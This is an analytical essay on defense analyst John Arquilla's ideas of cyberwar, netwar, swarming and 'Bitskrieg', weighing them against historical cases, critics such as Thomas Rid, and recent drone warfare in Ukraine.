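# John Arquilla on cyberwar, "Bitskrieg" and AI-driven military conflict

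## Arquilla's career and his concepts of cyberwar and netwar

John Arquilla is an American defense analyst best known for two ideas, cyberwar and netwar, that he and the political scientist David Ronfeldt introduced in 1993. They used "cyberwar" to mean military operations that depend on knowing more than the enemy and disrupting what the enemy knows. Netwar was their term for conflict, mostly short of conventional war, in which the actors organize as networks and fight largely over information and belief. Many people now use "cyberwar" for computer attacks of any kind, and a good part of the dispute over Arquilla's work comes from this change in meaning. Arquilla later proposed swarming, a doctrine of attacking from many directions at once, and wrote about limits on cyberweapons and about artificial intelligence in combat.

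Arquilla took his doctorate at Stanford University and worked as an analyst at RAND, a nonprofit research institution in California that works largely for the US military. From the 1990s he taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, where he chaired the defense analysis department and is now professor emeritus. The biographical note in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* lists him as a consultant to senior leaders during the 1991 Gulf War and the Kosovo War of 1999. He drew opposite lessons from the two wars. In *Bitskrieg*, Arquilla (2021) argues that the coalition's information advantage over Saddam Hussein made possible General Norman Schwarzkopf's "left hook", the flanking march central to the ground campaign. In Kosovo, by contrast, 78 days of bombing did little damage to Serbian forces. In *Be Prepared*, a heise online interview from around 2001, he described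 a plan he thought better, in which special forces would work with small bands of Kosovar fighters to flush Serbian units into the open, where sensors could find them. Both accounts are a participant's recollections, and they favor ideas he was already promoting.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt edited *In Athena's Camp* (1997) and *Networks and Netwars* (2001). Arquilla's later books include *Bitskrieg*, which covers cyber defense and restraining cyberweapons, and *The Troubled American Way of War* (2026).

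### The argument of "Cyberwar Is Coming!"

Arquilla told heise online that he stepped into Ronfeldt's office at the end of a long day and shouted the word "cyberwar", and Ronfeldt immediately agreed. Eric Arnett had already used the word in 1992 for an automated battlefield of robots and autonomous computers. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), Arquilla and Ronfeldt rejected that picture on every point. They expected new technology to amplify what soldiers could do, and they thought much future combat would be slow and close-in.

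Arquilla and Ronfeldt's argument starts with organizations. Following the researchers Lee Sproull and Sara Kiesler, they held that people first use a new technology to do old tasks more efficiently and only later discover that it changes who knows whom and who works with whom. Cheap communication lets small, scattered groups consult and act together over long distances, and it carries information across the office boundaries that a hierarchy depends on. The information revolution therefore favors networks. Arquilla and Ronfeldt did not expect hierarchies to disappear, and they thought successful institutions would learn to combine the two forms.

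They then turned to the battlefield, which they compared to a chess game where one player sees the whole board and the other sees only his own pieces. The first player can win even if he starts with fewer pieces, and giving the second player more does not help him much. They defined cyberwar as conducting military operations "according to information-related principles." This means learning everything possible about an adversary while revealing little, and disrupting the systems, including even military culture, through which the adversary knows where it is, what it can do and why it is fighting. The aim is to turn the balance of knowledge in one's favor, especially when the balance of forces is unfavorable. The methods they list include computer intrusion, jamming, deception, intelligence collection and precision weapons. Cyberwar does not strictly require computers, and their main example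 of it comes from the thirteenth century.

That example is the Mongol conquest of Khwarizm, an empire covering much of today's Iran and Central Asia. By Arquilla and Ronfeldt's figures, about 125,000 Mongols faced nearly half a million standing troops and about as many reserves. The Mongols went around the defenders' forward line and ambushed the messengers riding between the front and the capital, Samarkand. The shah took the silence for good news. Then one messenger got through and reported that the frontier was holding, but that he had seen a large Mongol army a day's march away. The shah fled, the capital fell, and the frontier armies gave up. Meanwhile, the Mongols' relay riders brought news to their high command, often thousands of miles away, within four or five days.

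The story illustrates the thesis better than it proves it. Its numbers are inconsistent, since the same article later says the Mongols' opponents at Khwarizm were ten times their size. Speed and weaponry could also explain the Mongols' success. Their divisions could cover about 80 miles a day, and their bows outranged the enemy's by 50 to 100 yards. Arquilla and Ronfeldt reply that fortified cities and Western body armor offset these advantages, which is a fair but incomplete answer. Speed and knowledge are hard to separate here, since knowing where the enemy stands is of little use to an army that cannot get there first. Their best supporting evidence may be the Mongols' defeat by the Mamelukes of Egypt, who tracked Mongol movements and built a carrier-pigeon service faster than the Mongols' relay riders.

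Finally, Arquilla and Ronfeldt argue that armies must reorganize, because buying equipment will not be enough. In 1870 the French had an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse. It looked like a field gun, so they placed it behind the front with the artillery, where it had almost no effect. In Vietnam, American leaders used their excellent communications to interfere from Washington in battles that commanders on the spot should have run. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought the United States had fought the Gulf War largely on the right lines, but they noted in a footnote that good intelligence rarely reached the division commanders, for whom every major encounter was reportedly a surprise.

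They instead wanted units in the field to have wide freedom to act while the high command kept "topsight", a term they took from the computer scientist David Gelernter for an understanding of the big picture. Decentralization alone would scatter an army's efforts, and a clear view from the top tempts generals to micromanage. The gains come from combining the two, and from commanders who resist that temptation. In practice this might mean replacing divisions and brigades with smaller task forces drawn from all the services.

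Arquilla and Ronfeldt called the article a "thinkpiece" and the concept too speculative for precise definition. They conceded that rivals copy successful innovations quickly, and that once both sides are skilled at cyberwar, "big battalions" will probably be necessary again. The claim that a small force can beat a large one therefore holds only while the gap in knowledge lasts. Elsewhere they wrote more boldly that even an invading army of a million men on the Arabian peninsula could not hold out against an American cyberwar. The article's only support for such a figure is the analogy with Khwarizm.

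### Netwar: from propaganda to organization

In 1993, netwar meant trying to disrupt, damage or modify what a population knows, or thinks it knows, about itself and the world. Governments could wage it on each other, and the examples included American broadcasting to Cuba. *The Advent Of Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1996) shifted the emphasis from the target to the antagonists' organization. It defined netwar as societal conflict and crime, short of war, in which the antagonists organize more as sprawling "leaderless" networks than as tight hierarchies. This definition no longer covers a government propaganda station.

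The RAND studies distinguish three shapes of network. In a chain, as in a smuggling operation, goods and messages pass from one contact to the next, and the two ends never meet. In a hub network, as in some cartels, members reach one another through a central actor. In an all-channel network, every member can communicate with every other. All-channel networks used to be rare because they need so many links. With 100 members, an all-channel network has 4,950 links, while a chain or a hub needs only 99. Cheap communication makes that many links practical, which is why Arquilla and Ronfeldt ranked the rise of all-channel networks among the most important effects of the information revolution in *A New Epoch—and Spectrum—of Conflict*, the opening chapter of *In Athena's Camp*. Real groups mix the shapes, for instance with an all-channel council at the center and chains for operations.

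A network's effectiveness depends on more than its shape. In the closing chapter of *Networks and Netwars* (2001), Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed judging a network at five levels: its organization, the story its members tell about why they belong, its doctrine (the shared methods that let members act together without orders), its technology, and the personal ties that create trust.

The Zapatista uprising in Mexico was Arquilla and Ronfeldt's model case of netwar. On January 1, 1994, the Zapatista National Liberation Army (EZLN), an indigenous guerrilla force, seized towns in the southern state of Chiapas. The uprising was militarily hopeless, and open fighting lasted about two weeks. Human-rights and other nongovernmental organizations then converged on the conflict, in person and by fax and e-mail, and more than two years of negotiation and publicity followed. In Arquilla and Ronfeldt's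 reading, it was these activists who waged the netwar and kept the government from bloodily repressing the rebels.

The five levels fit the case reasonably well. The organization had indigenous communities at its base, the EZLN's own command above them, and around both a loose coalition of Mexican and foreign groups with no headquarters. The story was about indigenous rights and democracy, which foreign sympathizers could support more easily than a plan to seize the state. The doctrine was to press the government from many sides at once. The technology was ordinary, and the trust came from village ties in Chiapas and activists' contacts from earlier campaigns. RAND's Arroyo Center, which prepared a full study of the case for the US Army, put the heyday of this netwar in 1994 to 1996. Leaders on both sides later read RAND's analysis, according to *Networks and Netwars*, and in 2000 the Mexican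 high command expressed admiration for the concept.

The Zapatista case has limits as evidence for netwar. The network gave a weak force protection that its weapons could not, but it did not deliver the autonomy the Zapatistas demanded. It also worked on a government that cared about its reputation with voters and foreign investors, and the guerrillas themselves kept a military chain of command. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's violent example from the 1990s is weaker in hindsight. Bands of Chechen fighters, linked by ham radio and runners, drove back the Russian army, and in 1997 this looked like a network beating a hierarchy, but Russian forces returned and took the Chechen capital, Grozny, in 2000.

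The most direct challenge came from Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones, who argued in the journal International Security in 2008 that illicit networks are often weaker than hierarchies. Drawing on the history of clandestine groups, they described weaknesses that enthusiasts for networks had neglected. Secrecy keeps cells apart, so information does not flow freely. With no central authority, nobody can settle quarrels or stop a reckless local attack. As a network grows, it takes in people the founders do not know, including informers. The police can also listen in on any of the 4,950 links that make an all-channel network quick. On this view, Al Qaeda was more dangerous while it had a base and a command structure in Afghanistan than after it had to scatter.

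Arquilla and Ronfeldt had anticipated part of this. In 1993 they noted that networked adversaries might have quite hierarchical leadership, and they denied that decentralization alone was the key. The five levels also allow for failure, because a network without trust or a shared purpose should do badly. But if a network needs all five, its defeat can always be blamed on whichever one was missing, which makes the slogan that networks beat hierarchies hard to test. The practical advice is less affected by this problem. In *It Takes a Network*, Arquilla (2002) urged police, military and intelligence agencies to share information with each other as a network would, which is sensible against both fragile and strong networks.

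### Battlefields and power grids

While Arquilla and Ronfeldt were writing about armies, other defense thinkers considered how a country might use computers to strike an enemy's electricity, banking and communications without first defeating its armed forces. The journalist James Adams called this the strategic attack paradigm, and it came to dominate budgets and headlines. By about 2001, officials and reporters were calling any large intrusion a cyberwar. Arquilla told heise online that this was a mistake.

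In 1998 Arquilla published "The Great Cyberwar of 2002" in Wired magazine, a fictional scenario with crashing planes and power outages. He said in the interview that the story was mostly about psychological effects, above all the danger of not knowing who is attacking. Readers may still have remembered it mainly for the plane crashes.

Arquilla bases his case against the strategic attack paradigm on the history of air power. After the First World War, theorists thought aircraft could either support armies in battle or bomb the enemy's homeland so that armies would not matter. Battlefield use transformed war, but he argued that bombing civilians almost never made a country surrender. He argued that hackers who knock out power grids will do no better, since disruption frightens people less than high explosives do. The analogy is good on surrender, despite some awkward cases such as Serbia,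 which pulled out of Kosovo in 1999 after the air campaign that Arquilla criticizes. Historians still argue over how much the bombing contributed. The analogy is weaker on damage, because an attacker who wants only to inflict losses or delay a mobilization can succeed without breaking the population's will.

Two attacks on small neighbors of Russia show the difference between the two kinds of cyberwar. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, and up to 85,000 hijacked computers flooded the country's websites with junk traffic for three weeks. At the peak, on May 9, the attackers struck 58 sites at once. They knocked the largest bank offline for 90 minutes one day and two hours the next, without penetrating its network. The political scientist Thomas Rid gives these figures in *Think Again* (2012), an essay for Foreign Policy magazine. In his reply in the same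 issue, Arquilla stressed that 97 percent of Estonians did all their banking online. He put the costs at many millions of euros and estimated that an attack on an American scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That last estimate depends on damage growing in proportion to the size of the economy, which he did not argue for. No troops moved in Estonia, and the government did not put the memorial back.

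In August 2008 Russian tanks entered Georgia while hackers attacked Georgian systems, and Russia won in five days. Arquilla saw this as real cyberwar, a blitzkrieg on the ground accompanied by what he called a "bitskrieg". In 2012 he wrote that the attacks had "swiftly and nearly completely disrupted" Georgian command, control and communications. He later added that alarming mass messages to phones and computers sent refugees onto the roads, where they blocked Georgian units trying to get into position.

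*Understanding Cyberwarfare* (2018), from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, is more restrained. It finds that the attacks hampered the Georgian government's ability to react and communicate, which gave Russia time to shape the international story in the first days. It draws lessons from the attacks without crediting them with the outcome of the war. On that reading, Georgia was at least as much an episode of netwar, in the 1993 sense, as of cyberwar. Russia also had a far larger army, so its quick victory is little evidence of how much the hackers contributed. The war is a good example of computer attacks supporting troops, but because the larger force won, it is not evidence that knowing more can beat a bigger force.

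### The exchange with Thomas Rid

Rid had already made his case in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, in an article whose title, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, answered that of the 1993 paper. He argued that an act of war must be at least potentially violent, a purposeful means to an end, and political, and he found no cyberattack on record that met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated cyberattacks as new versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are as old as war itself. In the magazine essay he added that no known cyberattack had killed or injured anyone or damaged a building, and that a "war" without violence is a metaphor, like the war on obesity.

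Rid also made a technical argument that does not depend on the definition. His example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Building it took a skilled team, a lot of time and very detailed intelligence about one plant. The worm infected more than 100,000 computers but harmed only its target. A weapon like that cannot easily be turned on anything else, and once defenders discover it, they patch the holes it used. He concluded that the most damaging attacks were getting harder, and that Arquilla and Ronfeldt were wrong to claim in 1996 that the offense had the advantage.

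Arquilla conceded more in his reply to Rid than its title, "Cyberwar Is Already Upon Us", suggests. He agreed with Rid's doubts about strategic cyberwar and wrote that disruptive attacks alone are hardly a way to win wars. He also accepted that Stuxnet, which he preferred to call "cybotage", would not by itself end Iran's program. He defended cyberwar as a battlefield concept, with Georgia as his main example. He also cited a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, as proof that such attacks would cripple American forces, but most of its findings were still classified, so readers could not check this claim.

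Rid and Arquilla disagree mostly because they use the word "cyberwar" differently. Rid asks whether a computer attack alone can be an act of war, while Arquilla originally asked whether information decides wars that armies are already fighting. A country that loses its communications while tanks cross its border is at war by anyone's definition. Rid's essay hardly discusses this and mentions Georgia only once, in a list of alarmist claims.

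But Arquilla did not keep to his own definition. In the same reply he wrote of "the 2007 cyberwar against Estonia" and described foreign spying on American companies as a low-intensity form of cyberwar. He had complained about this loose usage a decade earlier, and Rid's objection is strong against it. Both men agree that nobody could say for certain who attacked Estonia. Rid takes the anonymity as a sign that the attack was not war, because war is a way of forcing a known opponent to do something, while Arquilla thinks it explains how aggressors get away with such attacks.

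John Stone criticized the definition in *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013), arguing that Rid had confused force, violence and lethality. Bombing an empty factory kills no one, but most people would call it an act of war. Rid replied in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that code can hurt people only indirectly, through the machines it controls. That is true, but Stone's argument is stronger, because many modern weapons also work through machines and Stuxnet did break physical equipment.

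Rid and Arquilla disagreed partly about facts. Rid thought that serious attacks were expensive and quickly used up, while Arquilla thought that the weapons, once built, would easily get past existing defenses and that small attacks would grow into large ones. In 2012 each could point to evidence. Stuxnet was expensive and narrowly aimed, while the flood of traffic against Estonia was cheap and crude, so the two men were partly generalizing from different kinds of attack. It is also unclear what happened to the Georgian army's communications in August 2008 and how much difference it made to the Russian advance. Arquilla's battlefield concept depended more on that than on anything Rid wrote about Estonia.

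## Swarming: many small units attacking from all sides

In 1993 Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that armies should reorganize around knowing more than the enemy, but they wrote little about how such an army would fight. They proposed swarming as the answer in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), a RAND study for the Pentagon. A swarming force consists of many small units, spread out but in close communication. They converge on a target, strike it from several directions at once, separate, and come together again for the next attack. Arquilla and Ronfeldt called this cycle "sustainable pulsing".

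The units can close in themselves, which is swarming "in force", or stay apart while their missiles, shells or aircraft converge, which is swarming "of fire". They do not have to surround the enemy. The main aim is usually to break up the enemy's formations and command so that it can no longer move or shoot effectively, rather than to destroy it physically.

### The four forms of fighting

Arquilla and Ronfeldt divided military history into four forms of fighting, each needing more information than the last. In a melee, everyone fights for himself, guided by shouting and waving. Massing came with drill, written orders and signal flags, which kept large formations together. In maneuver, a commander moves part of the army to hit a weak portion of the enemy with superior numbers. Frederick the Great used maneuver at Leuthen in 1757 to beat 80,000 Austrians with 36,000 Prussians, and radio later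 made it possible at the speed of tanks. Swarming needs the most information because many units must know where the others are and when to strike. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought only the new digital networks made it practical as a general doctrine.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own examples complicate this history. Parthian and Mongol horsemen swarmed without electronics. So did the Zulus, who could march more than 40 miles a day and then split up to attack an enemy from all sides with roughly equal force. Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that such cases were rare and that no army had developed swarming systematically.

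Several of their swarmers also lost. The British defeated the Zulus in 1879 after one early defeat. In the Second World War, German submarines spread out across the Atlantic and converged on a convoy when Admiral Karl Dönitz radioed orders to do so. The Allies beat them partly by decoding the radio messages and locating the senders. Ranking the four forms by how much information each one needs makes sense, but the idea that each form beats the one ranked below it is less convincing.

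### Pods, clusters and the value of arriving together

For ground forces, Arquilla and Ronfeldt suggested a "pod" of about 40 to 45 soldiers in ten light vehicles. Three pods would make a "cluster", and the army would have little need for battalions, brigades, divisions or corps. They estimated that one cluster could defeat a traditional battalion of 750 to 900 men and that ten clusters could defeat a division. The estimate for a division depends almost entirely on an assumption in a footnote, that one light vehicle in a swarm is worth one tank. Ten clusters have 300 vehicles, and an armored division has 250 to 300 tanks. Arquilla and Ronfeldt called their figures very rough and left out support from aircraft and missiles, which would help the swarm.

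A simple model shows what a swarm gains by attacking all at once. The model is the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, and the example here is an illustration, not Arquilla's own. Suppose two sides have A and B units. Each unit's quality, a or b, is the rate at which it destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at every enemy, the losses are:

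dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the fight, so a side's strength is its quality times the square of its number of units.

If ten units of quality 4 fight twenty units of quality 1, the ten have a strength of 4 × 10² = 400 and the twenty have 1 × 20² = 400, so the two sides wipe each other out. If the twenty instead arrive in two groups of ten, one after the other, each group has a strength of only 100. Destroying the first group leaves the better side with a strength of 300, or about 8.7 units, and destroying the second leaves it with 200, or about seven units. Only the timing has changed, so greater numbers help only if the units fight at the same time.

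The same arithmetic shows why dispersal is dangerous. A swarm is scattered between attacks, and an enemy who finds its units one group at a time can destroy them with few losses. The footnote about tanks also matters under this law. If one tank is worth four light vehicles, matching 300 tanks takes 600 vehicles, or twenty clusters instead of ten. But Lanchester's equations leave out surprise, hiding and panic, all of which Arquilla and Ronfeldt counted on heavily.

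### What a swarm needs and where it breaks

Units must communicate to attack together, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt admitted that swarming depends on communication far more than earlier ways of fighting do. The units must also act as sensors, so that the commander has topsight and the units themselves know much more than junior officers traditionally have.

But more communication is not always better. Two days before Waterloo, the French general d'Erlon kept receiving contradictory orders and spent the afternoon marching his corps back and forth between two battles without fighting in either. Units in a fully connected swarm could similarly waste time by constantly changing targets. As they had in 1993, Arquilla and Ronfeldt recommended a commander who has topsight but rarely interferes.

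An enemy who cuts communications between the units can destroy them one by one. Arquilla and Ronfeldt listed jamming, hacking, bombing communication centers, and high-power microwave weapons as ways to do this. They were especially worried about a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable most communications on the battlefield. They suggested hardened equipment and spare radios in lead-lined boxes. They also suggested plans for "fighting blind", such as moving to agreed positions and going on the defensive, which might save the units but would mean they stopped swarming.

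Supply may be harder still. For about 350 years armies have organized supply around delivering goods in bulk, but a swarm consists of small groups that are nearly always moving. Arquilla and Ronfeldt left the solution to others, noting only that a swarm might need as little as a tenth of the usual ground troops. They also accepted that more of the wounded might die, since it was unclear where surgeons could work on a battlefield without a front line.

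A swarm is also poorly suited to holding ground. Arquilla and Ronfeldt suggested that in a coalition the Americans could specialize in "hitting" and leave much of the "holding" to allies. They warned that a swarm would have trouble moving unseen among hostile people and would do badly against guerrillas with popular support. The doctrine therefore often needs allies on the ground, which the Americans had in Arquilla's favorite example.

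### Afghanistan in 2001

The idea had one promising test beforehand. In simulated exercises in early 1994, light American forces had to defend Saudi Arabia against an armored invasion. At first the special forces only scouted, and the defenders often held up the invaders but always took very heavy casualties. When the special forces' small teams also began picking out targets for strikes, the defenders won routinely and their casualties fell by more than 80 percent on average.

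The United States did something similar in Afghanistan in late 2001. American aircraft had bombed the country for about four weeks, with little result in Arquilla's view. Eleven special forces teams then joined the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition that was losing a civil war, and the Taliban fell from power within weeks. Arquilla told Congress in 2008 that the teams totaled under 200 soldiers, but he and Ronfeldt wrote "slightly more than 300" in RAND's *Swarming* (2003), a commentary for an aviation magazine. By Arquilla's account, the teams shared target information through a web page originally meant for ordering supplies, which let them direct aircraft much faster.

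Arquilla has put the enemy at 70,000 or more Taliban and Al Qaeda fighters. Comparing that force with only 200 American soldiers is misleading because, by his own figures, a few thousand Afghans fought directly alongside the Americans, and the Northern Alliance had perhaps 40,000 fighters on paper. Counting all of them, even without the aircraft, reduces the odds from at least 350 to one to roughly two to one.

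The Northern Alliance had fought for years without American bombers and had lost about 95 percent of the country. A month of American bombing had not broken the Taliban either. The Taliban collapsed after the teams connected the two forces, which supports Arquilla's claim that a few well-informed soldiers made the difference. But the 200 soldiers needed both forces. Without aircraft they could have done little more than raid, and without the Afghans they could not have held a single city. The weeks of bombing may also have weakened the Taliban more than Arquilla allows, and some Taliban commanders changed sides once defeat looked likely.

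It is also unclear whether all of this was swarming. The air strikes fit swarming "of fire" well, but the Afghans' advance on the cities looks more like ordinary maneuver. Arquilla also argued that more than 1,000 troops in small units would have left Osama bin Laden very little chance of escaping, which implies that 200 were too few to seal off a country. He blames the later insurgency on a return to large bases and traditional command. That may be partly right, but he and Ronfeldt had already said that swarms do badly against guerrillas with popular support.

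### The case for the many and the small

In *Worst Enemy* (2008), Arquilla used the Afghan campaign to argue for rebuilding the American military. As the writing scholar Spinuzzi (2009) summarizes it, the Army should become a force of the "many and small" instead of the "few and the large", modeled on the special forces and with as few as 100 to 200 troops per unit, mainly because a few big units can be in only a few places and are slow to get there. In a 2010 essay excerpted by History News Network, Arquilla counted ten Army divisions, three active Marine divisions and eleven carrier groups. The Army had been adding brigades, but he told Congress that this was only incremental change and that the brigade was no longer useful in an information age.

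Arquilla's best evidence from the occupation of Iraq was a network of more than 100 outposts, each with a platoon of about 40 to 45 soldiers. The outposts held only about 5 percent of the troops, and no enemy had ever overrun one. He believed they had greatly reduced the violence, because soldiers nearby could respond faster than units from big bases. The fifteen brigades in Iraq contained more than 400 platoons, so he thought the United States could open more outposts and still bring many troops home.

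However, the outposts were not the only change. In *War Is More Than Just a Numbers Game*, Arquilla gave equal weight to the fact that Al Qaeda had alienated the Sunnis of Anbar Province, who then became willing to deal with the Americans. The United States had also sent five extra brigades, which he considered unnecessary. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the fall in violence cannot show which mattered most. An outpost of 40 soldiers may also be safe partly because its attackers know that a brigade is nearby.

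The 2006 war in Lebanon is clearer evidence for small units, at least on the defensive. Hezbollah divided the south into about 75 zones and hid rockets in them. Its teams, often of four to six fighters, came out, fired and hid again. By Arquilla's count, they fired about 200 weapons at Israel on the last day of the war, as many as on the first day a month earlier. The teams were very hard to destroy, though it is easier to survive an army's attack than to defeat the army.

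Arquilla gave several reasons why the services resisted his ideas. The Navy was attached to carriers and the Air Force to bombing, and he thought each had shaped its doctrine to fit that attachment. Small units that coordinate among themselves also go against two old military principles, massing forces and unity of command. He thought the biggest obstacle was the fear that large conventional wars would return, for example if North Korea's million-man army invaded the South.

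He had two answers to this fear. The United States could move most of its tank and artillery units into the reserves, or it could trust small units with air and naval support to beat an old-fashioned army. He concedes much of the objection with the first answer, because the country would still have to maintain a heavy army. The second depends on controlling the air. Readers of Zenpundit's *Arquilla on the New Rules of War*, a 2010 blog post, objected that the Army must still be able to fight a national enemy in divisions and corps. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 proved them right that such wars were not over, but it also showed how dangerous it had become to bunch troops together, which supports Arquilla's argument.

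Arquilla also came to disagree with Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who introduced network-centric warfare in 1998. Cebrowski wanted to link sensors and weapons in shared "grids" so that, for example, one ship could fire at a target another had found. In 2000 Arquilla and Ronfeldt described swarming as a type of network-centric warfare. They complained only that writing on the subject was mostly about technology and left the organization of forces unclear. By 2008 Arquilla saw the concept as mainly a way to get more out of fleets built around carriers, while he wanted to replace large units with small ones. This was a little unfair to Cebrowski, who also supported "streetfighter", a plan for large numbers of small warships.

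### From soldiers to drones

In their 2003 commentary, Arquilla and Ronfeldt complained that some circles treated swarming as a specialty for autonomous machines. Machines do have advantages in swarming. Computer models of swarms, such as those from the Santa Fe Institute, used simple agents that followed simple rules without a leader, and this behavior is easier to program into machines than to teach to soldiers. Machines can also exchange data faster than people can talk, commanders can accept losing them, and a drone swarm has no wounded to care for.

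Arquilla wanted forces that mix humans and intelligent machines. In 2000, he and Ronfeldt had doubted that a military swarm should be fully autonomous, because its units might waste their fire or crowd onto one target. Somebody had to keep track of the whole campaign. They also thought that organization was a bigger obstacle than technology, and an army that simply hands drones to its existing brigades has not reorganized. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, applied Arquilla and Ronfeldt's sequence from melee to swarming to robots. It also described research at the Naval Postgraduate School, Arquilla's own institution, that was working toward an aerial dogfight between two swarms of 50.

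People now use the word "swarm" both for large numbers of drones and for drones that coordinate with one another. Russia's attacks with Shaheds, one-way attack drones of Iranian design, clearly fit the first meaning. The share of Shaheds that hit their targets rose from under 10 percent to nearly 20 percent, according to *The New Salvo War*, an analysis by the Washington research center CSIS. CSIS credits Russian adaptation, including overlapping flight paths and staggered timing that force the defenders to divide their efforts. Planners can arrange both before launch, so the drones don't need to communicate with one another.

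Arquilla and Ronfeldt would probably have called this a swarming of fire. In 2000 they compared such attacks to bees, which sting once and die, and swarming in force to ants, which attack again and again. The staggered timing does not contradict the Lanchester example, because the Shaheds are meant to get past the defenders, not destroy them. Still, about four in five hit nothing, and CSIS describes the strikes as part of a punishment campaign, the kind of bombing Arquilla thinks rarely wins wars.

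Coordination is harder to establish. Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. They imagine two groups of 500 drones. In one, a single operator runs scripted formations and each drone picks a nearby target. In the other, the drones share one picture of the battle and divide the targets among themselves, one drone to each, even when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick count only the second group as a swarm. They think current practice merely automates mass and maneuver, and so is an evolution rather than a revolution. Bates's company sells software for this kind of coordination, so the strict definition suits her business, but the distinction is useful.

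Other writers say that swarms have already arrived. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that Ukraine had used AI-coordinated swarms in combat with software from a company called Swarmer. It cites a definition under which three drones are enough if they act autonomously and as a group. Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones* in September that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. Some of the disagreement is about dates, since this war changes a lot in a year, but most of it is about the definition. Three cooperating drones are an advance on three separate ones, but they are far less capable than 500 that reassign targets among themselves.

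Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own test, which differed from both, was whether dispersed units converge, strike from several directions and separate to strike again. They counted submarines under an admiral's direct orders as swarming. By this test, small drone crews who hide, share targets and hit the same column from several places are swarming, even if their drones don't communicate with each other. Such crews resemble the pods Arquilla and Ronfeldt described in 2000 more closely than a hundred Shahed drones do.

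American programs have so far concentrated on numbers. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Bates and Quick complain that the Pentagon has paid for hardware and neglected the software that would let drones work together. *Achtung Swarm*, a 2025 article from Marine Corps University, compares today's drones to the tanks and aircraft of the First World War, which armies used singly or in small groups. It proposes a "swarm maneuver group" that would use drones in mass. Arquilla and Ronfeldt made much the same comparison in 2003, noting that the tank realized its potential only after the Germans created panzer divisions.

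Jensen (2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for swarming in *The Art of Swarming*, a CSIS report from October. He argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, and that drone swarms can make attacks viable again if commanders have a clear concept for using them. He explores how US forces could do this in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Jensen had called himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast" in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023). For much of the war in Ukraine, drones have been better at stopping attacks than at making them succeed. But his insistence on a concept fits Arquilla's view that new weapons achieve little without a new doctrine.

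Swarms' vulnerability to microwave weapons has become more serious since 2000, when Arquilla and Ronfeldt noted that such weapons were too bulky and short-ranged for the battlefield. CNAS (2025), another Washington research center, now rates high-power microwaves as the technology most capable of defeating swarms. A drone that finds its own target can keep going when an enemy jams its radio, but a strong enough microwave pulse can disable the electronics of many drones at once, however well they coordinate.

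## Bitskrieg, cyber defense and limits on how cyberweapons are used

A swarm works only while its units can trust their communications, and Arquilla thinks most Western networks are not trustworthy. In *Bitskrieg*, he argues that countries need a new kind of computer defense and that armies must reorganize around information before an aggressor does. He also wants governments to agree on limits on how they use cyberweapons.

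The title refers to the military part of the argument. Arquilla sees Bitskrieg as the successor to blitzkrieg, with information flows guiding small units and their long-range weapons. One of his examples, reprinted in Military Times' *What you should know about Bitskrieg* (2021), is the destruction of more than 100 trucks full of Taliban troops in one night. The convoy would be on the road for hours, so an enemy who knew about it had plenty of time to strike. In an interview with OODA Loop, a security website, Arquilla used the term more broadly, counting a power cut that hackers caused in Ukraine as "strategic" Bitskrieg.

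### The "cool war" and the causes of weak defenses

Arquilla describes the present as a "cool war", in which states, criminals and hackers constantly spy, steal, extort and disrupt without open fighting. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' files, admitted that hackers had got into its records. Within a month, the estimated number of people affected grew from about four million to more than 20 million. Arquilla's own classified file was among those taken. According to the United Nations, North Korea had stolen roughly $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges by mid-2019 and used it for its nuclear weapons program. Arquilla calls this "strategic crime" and compares it to Elizabeth I's quiet encouragement of pirates who helped fill England's treasury.

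The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought defense was the stronger form of fighting. Arquilla believes computers have reversed this, because attackers need few people, can hide, and have a vast number of targets. Following the political scientist George Quester, he expects conflicts to multiply when attacking seems to take few resources and carry little risk. His cases show that many attacks succeed, but not what share of them do, since failed attacks rarely make the news.

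He blames the weak defenses mainly on the market, and Samuel's *Review of John Arquilla, Bitskrieg* (2022) summarizes his reasoning. Buyers cared about price and convenience, so manufacturers neglected security, which proved hard to add later. Governments often correct such failures with regulation, but the public feared for its privacy. Security companies kept selling the firewalls and antivirus programs they had invested in. In Cyber Talk's *A call to face the changes reshaping our world* (2021), Arquilla says government should set security standards, as it does for many other products. But regulation could also weaken security. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted a chip that officials could unlock.

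Arquilla told OODA Loop that American cyber defenses are among the worst in the world and that Russia, China and North Korea have far better ones. He gives little public evidence for this ranking. Closed countries have fewer exposed systems and more control over them, but Russia's defenses have not looked impressive since 2022. In July 2025, for example, a hack forced the airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights.

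### The change in battle

Arquilla considers blackouts and theft less dangerous than a military losing its communications during a fast battle. His best recent example comes from eastern Ukraine, where hackers got into a phone app that Ukrainian soldiers used to speed up artillery fire. They located the guns, and pro-Russian forces shelled them. The size of the effect is doubtful. CrowdStrike, the security firm that reported the hack in 2016, first linked the hack to the loss of more than 80 percent of Ukraine's D-30 howitzers, then cut the figure to 15 to 20 percent.

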